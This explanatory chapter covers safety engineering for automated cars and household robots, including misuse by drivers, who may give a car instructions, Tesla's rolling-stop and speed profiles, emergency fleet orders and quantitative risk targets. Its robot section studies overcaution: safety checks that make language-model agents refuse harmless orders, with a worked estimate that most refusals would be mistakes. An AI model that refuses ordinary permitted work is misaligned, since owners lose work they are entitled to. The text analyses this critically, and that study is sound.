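NHTSA's figures on visible hazards help in choosing how long a driver can look away before an alarm sounds. In the worst case, the driver looks away just as the hazard comes into view. An alarm after five seconds would then have sounded after the impact in 50 of the 109 crashes, and an alarm after two seconds in eight. The driver also needs time to react, so even two seconds is long for crashes that happen soon after the hazard appears.

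A shorter limit also produces more false alarms, since drivers look away to check mirrors and read signs. If a driver takes 200 ordinary glances an hour and 1% of them last over two seconds, the alarm sounds twice an hour. If 10% do, it sounds every three minutes, and many people will switch the system off or look for a way to fool it. One solution is to vary the limit, allowing a longer glance on an empty, straight motorway at moderate speed and a much shorter one near a junction or when the car detects something it can't identify.

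The developers should also decide what the system does when the driver ignores an alarm. It is safer for the system to keep steering, sound a louder alarm and slow the car with its hazard lights on than to switch off, because switching off would leave nobody steering.

### A procedure for a motorway system that works anywhere

Suppose a developer has designed a Level 2 feature for motorways, but drivers can switch it on anywhere. The developer can begin by listing who will use it and what they want, then identify the misuse that the design makes easy or tempting for each motive. Removing the opportunity for misuse is preferable, because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation. If that isn't possible, the developer can try to detect the misuse or, failing that, limit the harm.

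| User and motive | Misuse the design invites | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tired commuter who wants help on the last stretch home | Switches it on on a rural road with junctions | Remove: refuse to start except on mapped motorways |
| A driver who drops a phone | Looks down for several seconds | Detect: track the driver's eyes and sound an alarm quickly |
| A driver who is late | Holds down the accelerator and assumes the car will still brake | Remove: keep emergency braking on whenever the car is steering |
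| A driver avoiding a pothole | Turns off the steering without noticing | Remove: pause the steering and resume it automatically |
| A driver who has lost access after ignoring alarms | Restarts the car to get the feature back | Remove: keep the suspension in force after a restart |
| A driver who finds the alarms irritating | Covers the camera | Detect: refuse to start while the camera is blocked |
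| A holidaymaker who trusts the car in heavy rain | Drives at full speed on a wet road | Limit: lower the maximum speed when the road is wet |

McGee's last drive involved the first three rows and apparently the fifth. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore suggested suspending Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. A driver with 23 forced disengagements in three months would have reached that limit early. The experts conceded that keeping Autosteer off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. But he would have had to steer the car himself, which would have made it harder to search the floor for a phone.

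The map restriction needs its own specification. A service road may run 15 metres from a motorway, so a position error of that size could let the feature start on the service road. The developer can make the feature check for other evidence, such as lane markings or a central barrier, and refuse to start when the evidence conflicts. The feature must also hand control back before the motorway ends. At 120 km/h, giving the driver 15 seconds' notice means starting the handover 500 metres before the exit. If the driver hasn't responded by the exit, the car should be slowing down.

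Each remedy may invite a new misuse, so the developer has to repeat the procedure after every change. A week's suspension, for example, gives some drivers a reason to buy a device that imitates a hand on the wheel. If such devices are on sale and the cars' data suggest that people use them, the developer can predict this behaviour as well as any other, although some would call it feature abuse and leave it out of the analysis. The developer can also look for a steering force that is too steady to come from a human hand.

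## Who may give instructions, and which to refuse

People can work around a system, as a driver does by covering a camera, but they can also change its objective while it is running by telling it to do something else. If a passenger on the way to the airport asks for the railway station instead, the car has a new goal, and nobody checks that goal before the car acts on it. Its developers therefore have to decide beforehand who may give instructions, what each person may change, and which limits apply no matter who is speaking.

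### Five people and one car

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* already defines several of these roles. A passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but has no part in operating it. A *remote assistant* may give the car information, advice or a new goal. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is instead a *remote driver*. The table applies these definitions to a privately owned Level 4 car and fills the gaps with reasonable choices.

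| Who | What they may change | What they may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who may ride; where the car may go within its operational design domain (ODD); comfort settings | The ODD itself; the priority of safety goals |
| Passenger | The destination; the route; when to stop and get out | How the car treats red lights, speed limits and other people |
| Remote assistant | The car's next goal; its answer to a question it has asked; whether it should stop | The rule against driving at a person the car has detected |
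| Police officer | Whether the car goes or waits; which streets it may use; whether it moves at all | The rule against hitting anyone |
| Bystander | Nothing, but may report a danger | The destination, the route or any setting |

The bystander's row depends on the difference between an instruction and information. Someone who bangs on the window and shouts that a child is under the car has no authority over the car, but it should still stay where it is, because the claim may be true and waiting does little harm. People can exploit this. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that activists in 2023 immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Developers can require less authority for a request for more caution than for a request for less, but they still have to decide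 how long an unverified request stays in effect.

Each of the five people has authority over different things, so a single ranking of them would not work. An officer can close a street, but has no reason to choose where the passenger goes instead. A passenger may ask to get out at any time, but on a freeway the car should take the next exit and stop there.

Even a police officer can give an order the car can't safely follow, such as a gesture directing it onto a freeway outside its ODD. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers a similar problem with driverless lorries. Remote staff must follow a first responder's directions when a lorry has to take a detour. If the detour conflicts with a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure the lorry can park legally while someone checks whether it can take that route. Similarly, a robotaxi at the freeway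 entrance could move out of the way, stop and call its remote staff.

### The rolling stop

From October 2020, some Tesla owners could choose a setting that let their cars break a traffic law. The cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Its "rolling stop" function let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this:

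1. The user had enabled the function in the profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. No part was faulty, and the filing's account of the cause describes how the function was designed to work. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles, and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

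Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. With half a second's delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 2 mph needs about half a metre to stop. At 5.6 mph, the highest speed the filing allows, it needs 1.7 metres and has nearly eight times the energy. Both distances are short, so the function added little danger when the car had detected everyone nearby.

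A full stop matters most when the car has failed to detect someone, because it gives the sensors and the supervising driver time to look again. Waiting behind a school bus protects a child the car can't yet see in much the same way. The fourth and fifth conditions removed the protection of a full stop whenever the car detected nobody, even if someone was there.

Green Car Reports notes that rolling through stop signs violates most state laws. Tesla removed the function even though the owner's consent was the first condition on its list. But Tesla decided on the recall itself, so no court or regulator ruled on whether a maker may offer such a setting. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reports that the reasons again included incomplete stops, as well as failures to follow speed limits.

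### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla widened the choice of driving styles in October 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that version 14.1 of the software introduced a profile called Sloth, and that Mad Max returned shortly afterwards. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, describes five profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
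|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusting to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Sloth is the default profile, but the car saves the driver's last choice. Sloth is also the only profile the manual defines in terms of the speed limit.

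According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. The scroll wheel, which drivers had used to set exactly how far the car's maximum speed could differ from the speed limit, now switches between profiles. A driver who selects "Hurry" therefore gives a vague instruction, which Tesla's software converts into a maximum speed. Under the notes, the driver is still responsible for the car's speed at all times.

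Some drivers reported on social media that Teslas in Mad Max mode exceeded speed limits. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reported on 24 October 2025 that NHTSA was asking Tesla for information. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the agency's statement that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws.

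NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation on 7 October. According to the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency's letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), cites 62 complaints and 14 crash reports that companies must file. The letter concerns red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, improper lane use and railway crossings, and does not mention speed profiles.

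In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every warning the system gives when it does something that may break a traffic law. It also asked whether an attentive driver could intervene in time. That question still matters for the profiles, because holding the driver fully responsible makes sense only if the driver has a chance to prevent the violation.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver who could be held responsible. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner alleges that about 1,000 vehicles can exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence is three video links, and the agency lists no crashes. NHTSA has made no finding on this allegation, and its earlier steps did not amount to a finding that the profiles are defective.

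### May a maker offer an unlawful setting?

Supporters of fast profiles can point out that any ordinary car will break the speed limit if its driver presses the accelerator, and nobody thinks this makes the accelerator unlawful. On this view, a fast profile is a more convenient way to speed, and the driver is already legally responsible for using it.

Selecting a speed profile differs from using the pedal, where the driver decides when to speed and by how much. With a profile, the driver decides once, and the software applies that decision on streets the driver hasn't thought about. If Tesla designs a profile to exceed the limit, it also can't treat the speeding as misuse, because a driver who selects the profile is using it as intended.

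Other people, who have no say in the choice of profile, bear much of the risk. Suppose a child steps out 14.5 metres ahead of a car in a 25 mph zone. With the same delay and braking as before, a car travelling at 25 mph stops just in time, but one travelling at 35 mph hits the child at about 27 mph.

The argument for exceeding the speed limit is better on freeways where most people drive well above it, since keeping to the limit may also raise the risk of a crash. This supports a narrow rule, such as matching the measured speed of traffic up to a fixed margin over the limit, on roads where the maker has evidence that doing so is safer, but not a profile that also speeds on an empty street.

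California has a similar rule for automated driving systems. To deploy one, a manufacturer must certify to the state's DMV that the system is designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer, so a passenger's late flight doesn't justify speeding. The rule doesn't cover driver assistance, including Tesla's profiles for supervised driving, but the principle suits them too. Makers can vary acceleration, lane choice and following distance within the law. A driver who insists on speeding can still press the accelerator, which leaves the decision with the person responsible for it.

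### Ordering a fleet out of an area

An emergency official can change the objectives of hundreds of autonomous cars at once. California's legislature created this power in 2024 after complaints from public safety officials in San Francisco. According to a California State Assembly paper, the DMV updated its regulations on 28 April 2026, and the duty to answer officials' calls began on 1 July.

Certain officials, including dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and medical crews, can send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies an area by its address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and the official decides how long the order lasts.

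The two minutes cover only the company's direction to its cars, which may take longer to leave. If the edge of the area is 500 metres away and traffic moves at 20 km/h, a car needs another minute and a half. In the traffic jams common around emergencies, it may need much longer. An official who has to clear a street before a building collapses should allow for the cars' travel time as well as the company's response time.

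Companies must also run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Officials standing beside a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. Whoever answers must know the car's situation. The company must have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

This standard is demanding. During the power cut of December 2025, the company kept a San Francisco dispatcher on one call for 53 minutes. Officials' calls can surge in a disaster, just as the cars' requests for help did that night, so the company has to have enough staff on the line to handle the peak.

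California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports the DMV as saying that breaches of an area order may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. Some of the rules may face a legal challenge. The legal blog Inside Global Tech suggests that federal law may override California's design requirements, such as the voice link, but it treats area orders separately, as rules of the road.

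### Telling a false order from a real one

The DMV's definition lets officials send area orders by "commonly available communication methods". This helps a fire chief who has only a phone, but a phone call or an email doesn't prove who it came from. The California DMV's *DMV Warns of Fraudulent Text Scam Asking for Toll Payments* advises people who receive a suspicious text to verify it through official channels. A robotaxi company needs a similar check that takes less than two minutes.

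When an official gives notice that they want to send orders, the company has 30 business days to provide everything needed to start. The two sides could use that time to agree, before any emergency, on a list of authorised senders, a secure way to sign messages, and a number at the dispatch centre that the company can call back. Makers must separately certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". But a false area order would reach the company's staff first, so they also need a way to check orders.

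Sometimes an order will arrive without full proof. Let p be the chance that it is real, H the harm from ignoring a real order and C the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is better when

pH > (1 − p)C.

If ignoring a real order is 100 times as harmful as obeying a false one, the company should obey whenever the probability that the order is real is above about 1%. So if the company is told to avoid three streets, it should direct its cars out at once and call the dispatch centre while they leave. Staff can also check the cars' cameras for smoke or fire engines.

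The same calculation gives a different answer for other orders. Closing a whole city for a week would strand many passengers, so C is much larger. An order that sends cars past a barrier could kill someone. The company should ask for stronger proof for larger, longer or more dangerous orders, and should let an unconfirmed closure expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, anyone who learned that the company obeyed every message could keep its cars off the streets.

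Strict proof requirements can also exclude people who should be allowed to give instructions. Firefighters who come from another county to help with a wildfire may not be on the list of approved senders. They need another way to give instructions, such as the emergency line, where a person can confirm their identity with the local dispatch centre.

Even a genuine order from an official doesn't justify every movement. If an official orders a car to move just after it has hit a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath, and its remote staff should tell the official why.

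### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

A robotaxi accepts only a few kinds of instruction, but a household robot that uses a language model can accept any sentence. Its developers can't list the permitted instructions in advance, so they have to give it a way to judge instructions that nobody foresaw.

Google DeepMind's AutoRT, presented in January 2024, used a language model to propose tasks for a fleet of robots. The model's instructions included a set of written rules called a "robot constitution". The first rules drew on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, beginning with the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Others ruled out tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. In case the model didn't follow these rules, the robots were also set to stop automatically if the force on their joints became too high,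 and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

Broad bans like these are easy to check but would make a household robot nearly useless, since it couldn't chop a carrot or switch on a kettle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for more precise rules. *Semantic safety* concerns dangers that depend on what things are and how people use them, so a robot can't prevent them just by avoiding collisions.

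The team used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate undesirable situations, and released the collection as the ASIMOV benchmark. Models judge whether an action is acceptable, and their answers are compared with people's. Models also wrote constitutions from the same kinds of data, then amended them by adding exceptions where a rule was too crude. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3% agreement with people, which was higher than with human-written constitutions or none, though the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six.

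A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025 with the paper *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* It uses generated images and videos of safe situations becoming unsafe to test whether a model notices the change and steps in. It also tests limits that depend on the robot's body, such as how much it can lift. The researchers trained models to reason explicitly about these limits, and the models kept to them better as a result. These are mostly tests of judgement, and a model that recognises a danger in a video may still control a robot badly.

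*SafeAgentBench*, released by Yin, Pang and colleagues in December 2024, tests how agents respond to dangerous orders in a simulated home. Agents are programs that turn an order into a series of actions. The benchmark has 750 tasks, some hazardous and some safe, and covers ten kinds of hazard. The researchers tested nine agent designs. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model inside the agents made little difference.

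Adding a separate safety check made the agents refuse more hazardous tasks, but they also refused some harmless ones. The models in these tests are old, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about current robots. The trade-off between obeying dangerous orders and refusing harmless ones will last longer, because it comes partly from how rare dangerous orders are.

Suppose one household order in 1,000 is dangerous, and a robot refuses 90% of dangerous orders and 5% of harmless ones. Of every 1,000 orders, it will refuse about 0.9 dangerous ones and 50 harmless ones, so more than 98% of its refusals will be mistakes. Its owner will soon learn to rephrase every refused order or switch off the check. Yet the robot would score very well on a benchmark that reports only refusals of dangerous orders.

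### Refusing, asking and obeying in part

A robot needs more choices than obeying and refusing. Its developers can have it consider each order in four steps:

1. If the speaker has no authority over the matter, the robot doesn't follow the order, but it takes account of any danger the speaker reports.
2. If every way of carrying out the order would break a hard limit, the robot refuses and explains why.
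3. If a missing fact could change the decision, the robot asks, provided that the speaker is likely to know the answer and waiting is safe.
4. If a safer version would serve most of the purpose, the robot does that and tells the speaker what it has left out.

In a fourth-floor flat, the living-room window opens onto an enclosed balcony, but the window in the child's bedroom has a long drop below it. A filter that checks only the words of the order "Open the window" must allow it in both rooms or refuse it in both.

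| What the robot detects | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Living room, nobody near the window | Open it fully |
| Bedroom, with a curtain hiding part of the floor | Ask where the child is |
| Bedroom, with the child asleep across the room | Open it a few centimetres, lock it there and tell the parent |
| Bedroom, with the child standing on a chair by the window | Refuse, keep the window shut and alert the parent |

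A rough calculation shows when the robot should ask a question. If the annoyance of one question counts as 1 and the harm of a fall as 100,000, a one in 10 million chance of a fall in the living room gives an expected harm of 0.01, so asking isn't worthwhile. In the bedroom, where the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 100, and the robot should ask.

A person's answer to a robot's question may be wrong. Suppose a robot has been told to open a window and asks where the child is. A parent in the kitchen may say that the child is in the hall when the robot's camera shows a small figure behind the curtain. The parent can supply facts that the robot lacks, but the robot should not disregard what its camera shows, since a mistake could be fatal. Even though the figure might be a doll, the robot can open the window just a few centimetres, which lets in some air and is safe in either case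 as long as the lock stops the window from opening further.

Stopping can be unsafe. If a robot is helping someone down the stairs and hears "Stop", it should stop walking but keep supporting the person. A robot that refuses an order while carrying a hot pan still has to put the pan down somewhere safe.

Developers can test these responses by giving the robot the same order while changing the room, the people in it and what the robot can see. They should count how often the robot opens the window wide near a child, and how often it refuses or asks a needless question in the living room.

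## From these choices to safety requirements

Developers can measure how often a household robot opens a window wide near a child, but they can't judge from that failure rate alone whether the robot is safe enough. One failure in 1,000 encounters may be tolerable if the robot meets the situation once a decade, but intolerable if it meets it every morning. To set a safety requirement, developers of household robots and driverless cars have to combine the failure rate with facts about the environment and a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

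### Working out the number

The developers begin by naming a hazard. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists collisions and several ways in which an automated vehicle can harm its own passengers, including hard braking, moving doors, fire and an assault on board. For each hazard, the developers estimate how often the car will meet the dangerous situation (e), how often it will fail there (f) and how often a failure will seriously injure someone (s). The expected number of serious injuries is

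e × f × s,

which they compare with a target T. Rearranging this gives the highest failure rate they can accept:

f = T / (e × s).

The operating environment largely determines e, and the task set determines what counts as a failure. Foreseeable misuse adds situations that would otherwise be missing from the list.

Take the imaginary city robotaxi and the hazard that it hits a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. Its operational design domain (ODD) includes driving by day and night, and its task set includes stopping for such people when they are far enough ahead. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 0.02 of these pedestrians per million kilometres on the same streets, and the developers aim for half of that, 0.01. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

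| | Encounters per million km | Car fails to stop | Failures that seriously injure | Serious injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 0.005 |
| By night | 30 | 1 in 500 | 50% | 0.03 |

The robotaxi drives 70% of its kilometres by day, so its overall rate is 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0125. This rate exceeds the target by a quarter, and nearly three-quarters of the harm happens at night. If the developers improve only night driving, they have to cut its failure rate from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 700.

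Averaging day and night before multiplying would have hidden the problem. The average encounter rate is 44 per million kilometres, the average failure rate is about 1 in 1,240, and the average chance of serious injury is 26%. Their product is about 0.009 serious injuries per million kilometres, which appears to meet the target. The result is wrong because darkness makes the car more likely to fail and each failure more likely to cause serious injury, and separate averages don't account for the two rising together.

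The developers can now write a testable requirement: "When the car is driving at up to 50 km/h after dark, on a wet or dry street, and an adult in dark clothing walks into its path at least 35 metres ahead, the car stops before reaching them in all but one of every 700 encounters." They need a separate requirement for people who step out closer than that, for example that the car slows down beside parked vans and brakes as soon as someone steps out.

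If the car passes about 2,100 such tests without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 700. Showing by driving alone that the car causes less than one injury per 100 million kilometres would take about 300 million kilometres without an injury. Breaking the risk into parts therefore requires far less driving, but the tests measure only how often the car fails when someone crosses. If people cross that road twice as often as the developers estimated, the car can pass every test and still cause twice as many injuries as the target allows. The tests also have to vary, since 2,100 runs with one dummy on one street are not much better than a single run.

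### Removing the night and adding freeways

The developers could exclude night driving instead of improving the car. The rate would fall to 0.005, and the requirement would become one failure in 1,000 daytime encounters, which the car already meets. The developers would then need a new requirement that trips end before dark, even when a traffic jam delays them.

Adding freeways has the opposite effect. Pedestrians are rarer there, but a car at 105 km/h needs about 75 metres to stop on a dry road, compared with 21 metres at 50 km/h, so its sensors need a longer range. Freeways also add new hazards, such as the work zones that prompted Waymo's recalls. Suppose a car comes to a closed lane 100 times per million freeway kilometres, misses one in 100, and seriously injures someone in one of every 20 closed lanes it enters. That is 0.05 serious injuries per million kilometres. To meet a target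 of 0.01 for this hazard as well, the car must miss no more than one closed lane in 500.

Developers can handle misuse in the same way. Suppose passengers in a hurry open a door into traffic 20 times per million kilometres, a cyclist is close enough to hit the door one time in 50, and one such crash in ten causes a serious injury. That makes 0.04 serious injuries per million kilometres, four times a target of 0.01. The car therefore has to prevent at least three-quarters of these crashes, perhaps by holding the door shut while a cyclist passes. But a locked door is dangerous in a fire, so the developers also need a requirement for letting people out.

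Each hazard uses up part of the total harm that the developers are willing to accept. If they set a target of 0.01 serious injuries per million kilometres for each of 20 hazards, they have accepted a total of 0.2 per million kilometres, even if they never calculated it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The calculation works only for situations that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction, therefore sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The robotaxi's encounters with pedestrians might be sorted as follows.

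| | The car behaves safely | The car may cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses an empty street by day | An adult in dark clothing crosses at night |
| Unknown | Someone crosses on stilts, and the car stops as it would for anyone else | Two people carry a large mirror across, and the sensors detect only a reflection of empty road |

(An example stops being unknown once someone writes it in a table.)

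Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or by narrowing the ODD to exclude them. They can then test each one against a requirement. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which may involve driving in new places, generating unusual combinations of conditions in a simulator, or studying crashes involving other companies' cars. Once they find one, they can treat it like the known scenarios.

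Under ISO 21448, a car can go into service with some known and unknown hazardous scenarios remaining, but its developers have to argue that the remaining risk from both is low enough. The argument about unknown scenarios is always weaker, because nobody can count them directly. A long search that finds few new scenarios is evidence of low risk only if it covered the conditions in which the car will operate. A developer who has searched only city streets, even for years, knows little about the undiscovered scenarios on freeways.

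Scenarios can also return to an earlier category, as happened when a software release changed how Waymo's vehicles handled stopped school buses. Developers therefore have to repeat at least some of the sorting after every change to the software or the operational design domain (ODD).

### Where the target comes from

Nothing in the calculation determines T. Engineers, ethicists and lawmakers have proposed three main standards for setting it.

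ISO 21448 uses the *absence of unreasonable risk* as its safety criterion. In the car industry's safety standards, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral values make it unacceptable in the context. A regulator can therefore consider how easily the maker could have prevented a harm, so even a rare danger may be unreasonable if a cheap repair would remove it. But the criterion includes no numerical limit, so a company that uses it has to justify its own.

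Another standard is *positive risk balance*, under which automated cars have to cause less harm overall than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a 2017 German ethics commission and shows how little agreement there is on how much safer the cars must be. A 2017 study by Kalra and Groves popularised the view that being 10% safer than people is enough to justify deployment. In a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, people said they would tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but it would have to be 100 times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

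The *careful and competent* driver is usually a stricter comparison than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such people do 5% of the driving and cause 40% of the serious injuries. The remaining drivers then cause serious injuries at 63% of the average rate. A car 10% safer than average would still cause over 40% more serious injuries per kilometre than those drivers.

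This standard can also apply to a single manoeuvre. British law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a court can judge someone's driving at one junction without statistics. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus fails this test regardless of how few people it injures in a year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of these ideas. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles, designed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and so that their use will improve road safety in Great Britain. The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025. A year later, Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, still listed the Act's secondary legislation, guidance and approval processes as work to come. Developers therefore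 had the standard in the Act but lacked much of the detail on how to show that they meet it.

People also disagree about who should set the target. Draft EU rules would have let manufacturers define acceptance criteria for authorities to approve. The European Transport Safety Council argued in response that regulators should set the target and manufacturers should show that they meet it. That seems right for the overall level of harm, since it is a judgement about what the public should bear. Dividing the total among hundreds of hazards requires detailed knowledge of the system, so manufacturers are better placed to do that.

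### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, both with the same technical content. One is a Global Technical Regulation, GTR 26, a template that countries may write into their own law. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, approved it by consensus, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the vote record reproduced in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

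Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But a 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules cover cars from SAE Level 3 upwards. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the January 2026 draft, which the drafters changed only slightly before the vote. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, add details on misuse and fallback. The last column of the table draws on working papers from April to October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises.

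| Subject | What the rules require | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Describe the area, roads, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic | A common taxonomy for these descriptions |
| Driving task | Detect and respond to relevant objects and events; do not cause collisions; reduce the severity of unavoidable ones; obey traffic law | How to handle systems in which one AI model does all the driving |
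| Users | Guard against foreseeable misuse; show at once whether a feature has switched on; check that a person is ready before handing over | What a person must do to count as "suitably engaged" |
| Fallback | Reach a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody is available to take over or the person doesn't respond | What the car must do when expected remote support fails |
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to use on the road, with audits | How to divide duties between manufacturer and operator |
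| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk | How to test whether a safety case is suitable |
| In-service reporting | Monitor the cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities | Measurable criteria for each class of event |

"Mitigated risk condition" is the UN's name for what SAE calls a minimal risk condition.

Without a common taxonomy, one manufacturer's "light rain" may be another's "moderate rain". A regulator who wants to compare two ODDs, or to check whether a crash happened inside one, first has to work out what each manufacturer meant. Manufacturers can avoid this by using ISO 34503, but comparisons will be easy only if they all choose the same scheme.

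As Sidley points out, the rules set no numerical performance limits. The draft sets an objective, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", so the evidence for it has to come from the safety case. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, if a car has a collision during road tests by the manufacturer or the authority, the manufacturer has to find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer has to show before approval that it has dealt with the causes. Japan has pointed out that finding a cause is harder when a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators can't easily trace or reproduce the model's decisions.

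Overall, the rules require an automated car to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They may compare the car with a reference driver, judge its behaviour, or do both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. This flexibility is useful while methods are still developing, but two manufacturers could both claim to match a careful driver and mean quite different things.

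The list of who can be harmed is unsettled. In May 2026, a representative of the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the decision. The draft already lists animal behaviour among the things a car may encounter, but the definition of "other road users" could still affect which hazards need a requirement.

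Countries will apply the rules differently. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party to the agreement behind GTR 26 is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and to notify the forum in writing if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China's representative said at the January meeting that its national rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

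The next phase of UN work may deal with some failures that a car-by-car analysis misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed in October that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would have been useful during the power cut in San Francisco.

### The case for judging by overall harm

The best evidence for judging automated cars by the total harm they cause comes from Waymo. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared them with human crash rates on surface streets in the same areas.

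Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile than human drivers. They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions. Waymo employees wrote the study, but the crash reports are public, and only very large errors in the human baseline could explain differences of this size.

If these figures hold, replacing human drivers with Waymos prevents injuries, and a regulator who keeps the cars off the road over a rare fault may cause more harm than the fault does. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over some distance and robotaxis would injure 15, two of them because of a fault that people don't have. Banning the robotaxis until the company fixes the fault would prevent those two injuries, but human drivers would then injure 100 people over that distance instead of 15.

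The study's limits matter for Waymo's later recalls. It covers a period before the software release that led cars to pass school buses and before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, and its human baseline also excludes freeways. The results therefore give no direct support for freeway driving, but they are strong evidence about the streets where the cars had been driving.

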